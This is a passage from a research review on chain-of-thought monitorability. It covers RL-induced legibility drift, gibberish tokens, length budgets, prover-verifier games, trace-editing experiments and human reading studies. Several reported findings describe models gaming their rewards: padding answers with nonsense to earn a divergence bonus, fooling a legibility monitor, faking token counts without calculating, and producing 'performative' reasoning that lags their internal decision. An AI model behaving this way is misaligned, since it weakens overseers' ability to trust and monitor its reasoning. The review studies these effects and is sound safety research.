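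The conclusion about monitoring doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Suppose people give the right answer to a question 90% of the time, and a model's traces have the same distribution as theirs. Only the probability of the right answer changes.

| Model's probability of the right answer | Divergence from human text |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 0.999999 | 1.06 |

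The calculation for the third row is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001). The divergence keeps growing as the model becomes more certain, even though the wording of the reasoning stays the same. The last step in the table adds 0.69 to the divergence and less than 0.001 to the expected reward.

The reason is that the divergence is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x)\big)\right]}_{\text{traces}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x,z)\big)\right]}_{\text{answers given the trace}}$$

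Theorem 3 is about the total, and the traces' part of that total is always zero in the table. A limit on strange wording in traces would apply only to that part, and the theorem doesn't show that such a limit has any downside.

Sullivan and Koller grant that a change in the answers alone can produce the effect, but they argue that it still counts as drift. On a question that people usually get wrong, human text consists mostly of wrong reasoning followed by wrong answers. A model that kept the human traces but gave right answers would be pairing wrong reasoning with right answers, so its traces could no longer mean what they did in human text.

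This leaves out a simpler way to improve, which is for the model to learn to write what people who solve the problem already write. Suppose one person in ten solves it, and the model learns to do so 99.9% of the time while keeping the human proportions among the right solutions and among the wrong ones. The divergence is then about 5.9, much higher than anything in the table, yet every trace is one that a person could have written, with its ordinary meaning. Even when nobody has solved a problem, plain language may well be enough to express a correct solution, as it usually is for new mathematical proofs.

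Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how much reward a developer would lose by keeping traces readable. They cite the slight drop in performance from DeepSeek's reward for using one language as consistent with Theorem 3, but other results differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that stopped keeping to the required language when rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for staying in that language fixed the problem without reducing accuracy.

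Some evidence also suggests that the divergence in answers is real and avoidable. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several rewards on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, models trained on correctness alone had far worse perplexity on the reference answers than models fine-tuned to predict them. Training for correctness can therefore make a model give very low probabilities to some right answers, even as its success rate improves. But models trained with a reward based on the logarithm of the reference answer's probability had similar or better success rates and much better perplexity, so a high success rate doesn't require this kind of divergence.

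### Three small models and grade-school problems

Sullivan and Koller also hypothesize that drift in practice depends on whether the base model can already solve the task. If it can, reinforcement learning only has to make its existing behaviour more frequent, and the language should stay ordinary. If the task is new to the model, it has to find new behaviour, and new language appears as a side effect.

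They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions, using base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. These models are weak enough that easy problems can stand in for hard ones. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised learning, using different random seeds, for 30 runs in all. The reinforcement learning runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Because the models rarely got an answer right, these runs used large groups of 64 or 128 responses to each question.

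To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small chat models then read each fragment without the question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The legibility scores in the table add up the differences between the two training methods over all the cuts, and a negative score means the reinforcement learning traces were harder to follow.

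| Base model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Relative legibility to chat models | Relative legibility to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Before training, base models keep inventing new questions after they answer, until they reach the length limit. The reward checks the last answer, which was right 20% of the time for Qwen. In another 41% of cases, Qwen's first answer was right but its last was wrong. Qwen could therefore make about two thirds of its gain by learning to stop after its first answer, which is sharpening. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve more of the problems, and only their traces became harder to follow.

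Accuracy doesn't explain the difference. When Sullivan and Koller compared versions of the models with similar accuracy, the scores were −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and +0.01 for Qwen. They also confirmed that the models' answers depended on their traces.

The drift is mild. Asked for the cost of a dog's grooming after a 30% discount on $100, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning writes "The cost of the dog is $100" and later gives $70 as the cost of the grooming. In another trace, it writes "2 - 25 = 23". Many of its sentences begin with "The number of" or "The total number of", and the Gemma model repeats "Chicken sausages are 38." A person can follow nearly all of this, pausing occasionally over a mislabelled quantity. The legibility score probably reflects these slips and a wordier style. It also depends on where the last calculation falls in the trace, because no fragment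 includes the final tenth.

### Whether new tasks cause the drift

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it rests on three models. The thirty runs show how much results vary between seeds, not between kinds of model. Besides being more familiar with the task than the other two models, Qwen is larger, was pretrained on data that included a lot of synthetic text, ended up far more accurate, and was the only one for which reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning. Any of these differences could explain why its traces stayed readable.

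Of the two models that drifted, Gemma drifted less than Llama, even though the problems were newer to it, judging by both models' scores before training. Sullivan and Koller explain that a model that rarely earns a reward changes little. This is reasonable, but it means that drift should rise with novelty and then fall, and three data points can't confirm a curve like that.

It is also unclear how new the task was. A model with 8% accuracy in one attempt could still succeed often when given 128 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used. By that standard, Llama may also have been sharpening abilities it already had. A better test would train one base model on tasks ranging from those it can nearly always solve to those it almost never can, and check whether legibility falls as the tasks get harder.

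The last column of the table shows how well the other four runs of the same model and method understood each run's traces. The Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning understood one another's traces less well than the fine-tuned runs did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, and warn that a model trained on the same data may be no help as a monitor. But the fine-tuned runs had all imitated the same worked solutions, so one another's traces should be easy for them to read. Comparing these results with how well the untrained base model understands the traces would show more clearly whether the reinforcement learning runs had drifted apart.

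### High temperatures and nonsense tokens

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports a more deliberate attempt to produce strange traces. The researchers, part of the autumn 2025 cohort of the AI safety research programme SPAR, wanted models whose reasoning was unreadable but still useful, so that others could study them. They started from models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained them with GRPO on mathematics problems, with five responses per question.

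Sampling temperature had the greatest effect. On GSM8K, at a temperature of 1.5 and with a small bonus for unpredictable text, accuracy held steady or rose while more and more odd tokens appeared. At 1.3, or without the bonus, few or no odd tokens appeared. In one trace about saving for a phone, the model correctly works out that $800 − $240 = $560 and that $560 / $80 = 7 weeks, with fragments of code and characters from several other writing systems in between.

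A small increase in sampling temperature can make nonsensical tokens much more common. In the earlier example, a vocabulary has 100,000 nonsensical tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion, so a server sampling at a temperature of 1 picks one of them about once in 10,000 tokens. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. By a rough calculation, nonsense appears about once in 85 tokens at a temperature of 1.3 and about once in 11 at 1.5. GRPO can then reinforce the nonsense in any response that still reaches the right answer.

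After training on about 64,000 varied mathematics problems at a temperature of 1.5, a model still wrote some nonsense when the researchers sampled from it at the normal temperature of 1. This happened without the bonus, and they don't know why. In one such trace, the model writes "FFFFFF need to find the total number", with "FFFFFF" in place of a filler word.

The readable parts contained all the reasoning the problems needed, so the researchers concluded that the models had learned to ignore the gibberish rather than think in it. When they asked a model about its odd tokens, it couldn't explain them. It would be stronger evidence if a model trained on the same traces without the gibberish did equally well, but they didn't test this.

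Some of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several independent runs. Sullivan and Koller found the opposite with Llama and Gemma. The SPAR runs started from distilled models and used unusually high temperatures, so both results can be right, but neither supports a general rule about whether drift is predictable.

### Rewarding distance from the starting model

The SPAR researchers also varied the strength of GRPO's penalty for diverging from its reference copy of the model, from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative value rewards divergence. GRPO averages the divergence over text the model writes, rather than over human text as in Sullivan and Koller's definition, so it does detect nonsense in the model's output.

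With a negative penalty, the models often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added hundreds of meaningless tokens, such as a run of "!$". This was the easiest way to earn the reward because it did not require changing the reasoning. At a low temperature of 0.3, the traces often stayed fully readable even late in training, perhaps because the model almost never sampled the odd tokens that would have earned the extra reward.

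A more direct attempt, *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, had a similar result. It rewarded a small model for correct answers whose traces didn't look like human mathematics. After about a billion generated tokens, the model had found only ways to fool the monitor, not traces that were both unreadable and useful. Theorem 1 guarantees that such traces are compatible with a high reward, but small models evidently have great difficulty finding them.

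### Token budgets

The SPAR researchers also expected that a tight length limit might push a model into a compressed private shorthand. Their reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.002 for every token above or below a budget stated in the prompt. Trained on a mix of 10-token and 500-token budgets, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to write about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems, with 86.5% accuracy against 88.8% on the 500-token problems. On the 500-token problems, it sometimes invented a second problem to pad the response.

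By the end of a longer run with a budget of 50 tokens for every problem, the model mostly did no useful calculation and adjusted its text to hit 50 tokens exactly. In one case, it wrote that the speeds and the difference in times were known and that the result was 14 metres, which was wrong. GRPO's scaling probably contributed, because it magnifies small differences in length when all five responses to a question are wrong. It could similarly magnify small differences in DeepSeek's language reward.

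In another run, the researchers gradually reduced the budgets and left a margin with no penalty. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The traces were still generally readable, but they contained only a plan, and the model did the calculations in its answer. The researchers found no good example of compressed, unreadable reasoning that worked, which they find somewhat reassuring about token budgets. Abdulsalam and colleagues did get compressed steps from a length limit, but in their task the full solution couldn't fit, and the model had thousands of updates in which to find shortcuts.

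Pressure to write more may be riskier than pressure to write less. A reader of the SPAR report described training Qwen3-4B to forecast events. The task was so hard that the model's traces kept getting shorter, so the reader added a penalty for deviating from a target length. A target of 600 tokens, give or take 400, produced normal traces. A target of 1,000, give or take 200, produced strange ones, and a target near the original length of 1,600 produced gibberish. This is an anecdote, since the reader had deleted the logs, but it makes sense that a model with nothing useful to add would reach the target length with any text that didn't make its answer worse.

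Kwiatkowski and colleagues had a related problem with questions that need long answers and can't be checked automatically. Under their logarithmic reward, traces became very short and stayed that way. Rewarding length and penalizing divergence from the starting model kept the traces long but hurt performance.

### The price of readable solutions

A drawback of rewarding readability is better documented in a study from before the current generation of reasoning models. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer because the model solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were still correct but largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution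 was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, particularly on questions that the model couldn't reliably solve.

Their remedy was a game between models. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The large model is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its honest role and with wrong ones in its other role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats. After several rounds, the contractors could judge the honest solutions as easily as those from the starting model, and the model was much better at mathematics than at the start. But it was less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". Later work puts the two models' accuracies at about 60% and 80%.

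The results in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) suggest that the tax comes from requiring the same text to both solve the problem and be easy to check. Kim and Lee trained one copy of Llama-2-7B to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that a smaller model can check. On a set of grade-school problems, the solver alone got 57.0%, the translated solutions got 56.9%, and their version of the older method got 22.3%. The gap between the solver and the older method is much larger than the one Kirchner and colleagues found, so it may partly reflect a poor reproduction. Kim and Lee suggest that giving the older method no room to reason before it writes its proof may also have contributed to the tax.

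Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, but a matching answer doesn't mean the translation describes how the solver reached its answer. The translation may be enough for checking a result, but finding out whether the model considered cheating still requires the original trace, which this method does nothing to keep readable.

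### Recent tests of length penalties

Long traces are expensive, which gives most developers a more ordinary reason to put pressure on them. Length penalties need not reduce accuracy. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only to correct responses, only once accuracy is improving steadily, and only beyond a margin over the shortest correct response. It shortened responses by 33% on mathematics problems without reducing performance, and by 40% on logic problems while raising performance by 14 points.

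Rewarding shorter traces has mixed but not alarming effects on what they reveal. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of doing this. It measures monitorability by changing a model's input and testing whether a monitor that reads only the trace can tell that the change affected the answer. Monitorability mostly survived, and the shortened traces acknowledged biasing information about as often as before. Faithfulness mostly fell, mainly because the models' final outputs became less consistent, not because the traces lost information.

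*side effects of length penalty in rl* describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B that found more lazy shortcuts and more refusals on tasks involving fraud or deception, but no critically bad side effects. Reinforcement learning without a length penalty can make traces easier to monitor early in training. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, this depends heavily on the training data, particularly on its diversity and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. Sullivan and Koller's runs used a single set of arithmetic problems, so a broader mix might have left their models' traces easier to follow.

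## Editing experiments: do the words do what they say?

A model can write "let me check" and then do a sum that has no effect on its answer. To find out when this happens, researchers edit traces and see whether the answer changes.

### Three ways to edit one trace

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, examine how a distilled model works out the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and a leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal. It gets 419,430, works out that this takes 19 binary digits, notices the conflict with 20, rechecks its arithmetic and only then finds the mistake about the zero.

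The simplest edit is to stop the trace early and make the model answer immediately. After sentence 13, the model has chosen a method but hasn't converted anything yet, so forcing an answer there doesn't show how important the sentence is.

Another edit inserts an error. In a problem that asks how many binary digits a number has, a researcher might change 419,430 to 419,130. The answer should still be 19, because every number from 262,144 to 524,287 has 19 binary digits. If the model still answers 19, it may have ignored the edited step, or it may have used the wrong number and reached the same answer.

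Resampling removes a sentence, lets the model continue from that point many times, and compares the answers with those it gives when the sentence stays. Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 continuations from each sentence. In one trace, the model's chance of reaching the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply with sentence 13. Resampling detects these changes because the continuations include the sentence's effects on later reasoning. But it takes a lot of compute, because the study's average trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations.

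Researchers used forced answers and inserted errors before reasoning models existed. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used both and also replaced parts of traces with paraphrases. On most tasks, the more of the trace was paraphrased, the more often the model gave its original answer. This suggests that the model relied on the meaning of the text, not on information hidden in the exact wording.

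### Which sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's importance by the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers without and with it. Suppose 30 of 100 continuations reach the answer 19 without the sentence and 80 of 100 reach it with the sentence. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or 0.58. If the counts were 78 and 80, it would be about 0.001. The model often replaces a deleted sentence with one that means the same, so they leave out continuations that do this.

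Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 traces from a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, one correct and one wrong for each of ten competition problems. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. Calculations made up about a third of the sentences and had the largest effect on the answer when the model was forced to give one immediately. Under resampling, the most important sentences, which they call "thought anchors", were plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking. A calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but an earlier plan has often already determined that the model will do that calculation.

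The model's attention gave some support to this. Some attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen ones. However, the attention a sentence received correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences under resampling, and the attention measure is also affected by a sentence's position in the trace.

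In these traces, a sentence that announces a change of course often does change the course, as it would for a person. The study leaves out everything after the point where the model gives the same answer in more than 98% of continuations, so it doesn't cover the rumination that Marjanović and Patel found. The result also depends on the task. On problems with false premises, *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) found that the reasoning depended most on recalled facts and expressions of doubt. When the prompt told the model to acknowledge the false premises first, plans and calculations mattered most.

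### Steps with little effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use inserted errors to score each step of a trace. They slightly change the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately, and record how much its probability of giving its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

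$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

The second condition matters for steps that repeat earlier work. Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they contain errors. The score is (0.01 + 0.30)/2, or 0.155. The model doesn't need the step when the earlier steps are intact, but it uses the step when they contain errors.

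Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On competition mathematics, these made up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers put errors into the earlier steps and left a correct check in place. The model gave the wrong answer despite the check.

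The score relies on forced answers, so it has the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues identified. A step may have no effect on an immediate answer and still influence what the model writes next. However, a separate test supports the score. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So the model doesn't need the low-scoring steps once the trace is complete, but it may have needed to write them to find the others.

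Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on its own traces after removing half of the steps. They report that this cut the length of its reasoning by 66%, but their figures show a drop from 732 tokens to 488, or one third. Accuracy stayed at 88%.

### Correct solutions that models reject

If the text guides the model, the model should use a correct solution placed in its trace. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) tested this on AIME 2024 problems with two distilled models and one trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers split each trace wherever "Wait" or "Alternatively" appeared. After each piece, they inserted the full reference solution as though the model had written it, usually starting with "Alternatively," and let the model continue.

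Even when given the solution, the models often wrote thousands more tokens, doubted it, and sometimes replaced it with a wrong answer. On one problem, no model confidently reached the right answer. In another case, a model accepted the answer nearly 3,000 tokens later, citing "the time I have". The researchers found only two cases in which a model consistently accepted the solution from some point in the trace onward.

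The models had not found these solutions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show them discarding their own correct work. DeepSeek-R1 did discard its own correct work on the problem about seating eight people at a round table. Distrusting an inserted solution could be sensible, since its style differs from the model's own and a model should question an unexplained change of approach. Inserting wrong solutions in the same places would show whether the models reject correct ones less often. The study is also small and relies mainly on individual examples.

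### Answers settled before the trace reveals them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, ask whether a model has settled on its answer while its trace still reads as undecided. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU, which mostly requires recalling facts, and the much harder GPQA Diamond. They estimated the model's answer at each point in the trace in three ways:

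- a probe that predicts the final answer from the model's internal state
- a forced early answer
- another language model that reads the trace so far and names the answer it has committed to, if any

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader of the text could name an answer. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning and measure it as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA, where all three methods started near chance and improved together. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so the model's text lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions.

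On an MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe was over 90% confident in option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured the answer for an older version of the language. It switched about when the difference between versions came up in the trace.

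Boppana and colleagues also counted backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. These traces had 0.020 such events per step, nearly half the rate of 0.045 in the others, so the abstract's claim that the events occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief is too strong. The timing of reconsiderations was also inconsistent. They tended to follow a shift in the probe for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, but not on GPQA, and for gpt-oss-120b they tended to come before it.

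A probe can show that the information needed to predict the answer is present, but not that the model has finished deciding. The MMLU result is more convincing because the model could already give the answer when forced to. A person taking a quiz may also recognise the right option at once and still go through the others, but if thinking aloud, they would probably mention already having a favourite. Boppana and colleagues point out that a reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to reveal its confidence early or keep its text short.

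### Correct answers with invalid steps

Ordinary traces are hard to check by program, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used invented grade-school problems where the dependencies between quantities are known. A problem might give the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, then ask for the number of organs in the marsh. Numbers wrap around after 22, so 21 + 18 = 16. A program checks that each step uses the right quantities and does the arithmetic correctly.

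Models with 124 million parameters were trained from scratch on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces had no visible error in form or arithmetic. Their errors showed up only when a program compared them with the problem, and usually a step had used the wrong quantity.

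The 31.6% figure needs context. Of the 384 traces at 23 operations with no visible error, 234 used or produced a value that matched the right one by chance, and 119 contained a wrong value that a later step multiplied by zero. With only 23 possible values, such coincidences are common. Even so, by the paper's counts, valid traces at this level led to the right answer 94% of the time, compared with 32% for invalid ones. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

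Puduppully and colleagues then trained other models on damaged traces. In some traces, they shuffled together all the tokens in a share of the opening sentences. They replaced others entirely with traces from different problems.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
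| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The models trained on shuffled text wrote shuffled text, so none of their traces passed the check. But at 15 operations, the model trained with 30% of the text shuffled did far better than the model with no trace. The shuffled block still contained the right names and values, and the model could evidently use them in any order. The 82% for traces from a different problem is unimpressive because the model with no trace did better. Most problems in that column were short enough to answer directly.

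Another test shows how a habit can look like planning. Models trained on valid traces compute only the quantities that a question needs, which earlier work took as a sign that they plan. When Puduppully and colleagues changed the question but kept the text of the problem, the models sometimes still computed quantities that only the original question needed. This was uncommon, occurring in 3.7% of correct answers to standard problems with 20 operations, compared with 0.4% for the original question.

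### The case against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop calling these texts "reasoning" or "thinking" traces. They accept that writing the text improves answers, but they object to treating it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

Kambhampati and colleagues' main evidence is *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which trained models to find paths through mazes. The training traces were records of a standard search algorithm, so a program could check each trace that a model wrote. Whether a trace was valid correlated only loosely with whether the path was correct. Models trained on traces from other mazes did at least as well as those trained on correct traces, and accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed the two kinds. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text may matter more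 than its meaning.

The same work tracked models during GRPO training. Their solutions improved, but trace validity didn't necessarily improve too, and it stayed very low in models that had learned from other mazes' traces. One would expect this from outcome-based reinforcement learning.

Kambhampati and colleagues also reject DeepSeek's reading of the "aha moment". When a person says "aha", something in their mind has just changed. They argue that a model that writes it differs at the next step only by having one more token in its context. This argument doesn't rule out a change before the model wrote the word. The probe's output on the Python question changed at about the time of the realisation, though the mixed timing results show that such matches aren't reliable.

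One view is that the reasoning text may act as extra prompt text that makes a correct answer more likely, and that it sounds human because the model learned from human writing. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

### When the answer depends on the text

The best reply comes from problems too long to solve without writing. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, models trained with no trace or with another problem's trace did little better than always answering zero on problems of 20 or more operations. The model trained on valid traces still solved most 20-operation problems. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar mazes mainly change the layout, whereas longer arithmetic problems need more sequential steps than a model can do internally. They also cite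 a study in which rows of dots worked almost as well as a written trace on a puzzle whose parts a model can work on simultaneously, but did not replace traces that solve a problem step by step.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In Zhao and colleagues' test, accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were removed, and DeepSeek-R1's answers to GPQA questions became predictable only as the trace developed. Jose's test, which cut QwQ's traces at unreadable passages, provides weaker support.

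This answers a stronger claim than Kambhampati and colleagues make. They exempt research into how the text helps the model, and cite *Thought Anchors* as an example. A model can depend on its trace even when the trace is not a valid argument, as the model trained on 30% shuffled sentences did. A monitor reading a trace that the model depends on might still find a wrong derivation for a correct answer.

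It is less clear how much of this applies to the newest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and blamed some earlier negative results from Apple on a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have. OpenAI hides its models' traces, so outsiders can't edit them to check this.

### Whether people would pass the same tests

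People also misdescribe their own reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 work for the point that explanations given afterwards are meant to teach or persuade, and may reveal little about how someone reached a conclusion. Ericsson and Simon's think-aloud transcripts are a fairer comparison for model traces, though they are incomplete too. Students also get right answers from mistakes that cancel out. A mismatch between a model's words and its processing therefore doesn't by itself make it unlike a person.

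Some of the results would be much stranger in a person, such as correctly answering one problem while writing out the solution to a different one. But none of these studies tested its edits on people. A researcher could change a digit in someone's scratch work during a short break and see whether they notice, or hand them a correct solution halfway through a problem and see whether they accept it. Without such tests, nobody knows how often a person would carry on past an altered number as these models do.

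## How people judge reasoning traces

Language models that grade legibility disagree with one another, so people's judgments are the natural check on them. Researchers have asked people to rate how readable a trace is, to answer questions about what the model did, and to decide whether the model's answer is right. A reader can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. For example, someone may like a trace that misleads them, or notice a wrong answer because the trace is messy.

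### Ratings and mental effort

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, recruited four groups of 25 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers find study participants. Everyone saw the same five questions about which events in a person's life overlapped, with the model's answer and some reasoning. Each group saw only one kind of reasoning:

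- raw DeepSeek-R1 traces
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the fact
- correct steps that a program had assembled from the relevant facts

The readers rated statements about each text from 1 to 5, then rated how demanding and frustrating the whole task was. The last row of the table shows how well each kind of text worked as training data, which Bhambri and colleagues tested separately.

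| | Raw traces | Summaries | Explanations | Verified steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How easily readers could follow every step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Accuracy of models trained on the text | Best for three of four models | In between | In between | Among the worst for all four |

Raw traces ranked last on every statement about readability. Their average across those statements was 3.4, still above the middle of the scale, so readers found them mediocre and tiring but not incomprehensible.

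The exact figures are less reliable than the ranking. The paper calls them medians, but the median of whole-number ratings is always a whole number or ends in .5, so they are probably means. The test results also do not fit the table well. Bhambri and colleagues report no significant difference in mental demand between raw traces and either summaries (p = 0.055) or explanations (p = 0.21), although gaps of more than 1.7 points on a five-point scale should be easy to detect with 25 people in each group. Every other difference between raw traces and the alternatives was significant.

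### Readable text and useful training data

Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of text, always paired with correct answers. Models trained on the verified steps, which readers liked best, did about as badly as models trained on deliberately wrong steps.

The mismatch implies that a developer who chooses training text for its effect on accuracy won't also get readable traces. In this experiment, that developer would usually have chosen the text that people liked least. Raw traces may train models well because of their length rather than because they are hard to read. They are much longer than a 100-word summary, and Roytburg and colleagues found that longer traces help weak models more. Testing raw traces rewritten for readability at the same length would separate the two explanations, but the study didn't do this.

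Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve performance and writing separate explanations for users. This would spare users a lot of tedious reading, but they would have only the explanation to check, and a clear explanation can be inaccurate about how the model reached its answer. The readers in their study couldn't have detected such inaccuracy, because they rated whether the reasoning seemed complete and consistent with the facts and had no way to compare it with what the model did.

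### Two layouts against plain text

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, tested whether a better layout helps people understand raw DeepSeek-R1 traces. Their software uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort a trace into the four stages that Marjanović and Patel identified and write a short summary of each part. One layout shows the stages as four coloured blocks, and the other is a timeline that gives more space to stages with more steps. In both, clicking on a stage opens more detailed summaries and then the original text.

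Eighteen people recruited through a university mailing list used both layouts and plain text, with a different trace for each format. The table gives medians for the ratings and counts for the other rows.

| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of the trace spent on checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
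| Readers who found where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Readers who judged the model's answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The layouts clearly made the task feel easier, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of them to plain text, but people didn't finish significantly faster. The evidence that the layouts improved understanding is weaker. Both layouts display the share of the trace spent on checking, so readers only had to copy the number. Readers could also borrow from Gemini's summaries when they wrote their own. To find where the model became confident, they had to interpret the trace themselves, and on that question they did worse with the timeline than with plain text.

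The study can't show whether the layouts help people catch wrong answers, because nearly everyone judged the answers correctly even with plain text. The questions were easy. One asked how many years passed between a truce that expired in 1410 and a treaty of 1422, and 88% of DeepSeek-R1's steps on it were refining and rechecking. Several readers said the layouts made them notice how much of a trace was repetition, which is a gain in understanding even if it didn't change their verdict on the answer.

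### Which sentence changed the next one

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people tried to identify which earlier sentences in a trace had influenced a later one. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B working on 15 grade-school math problems.

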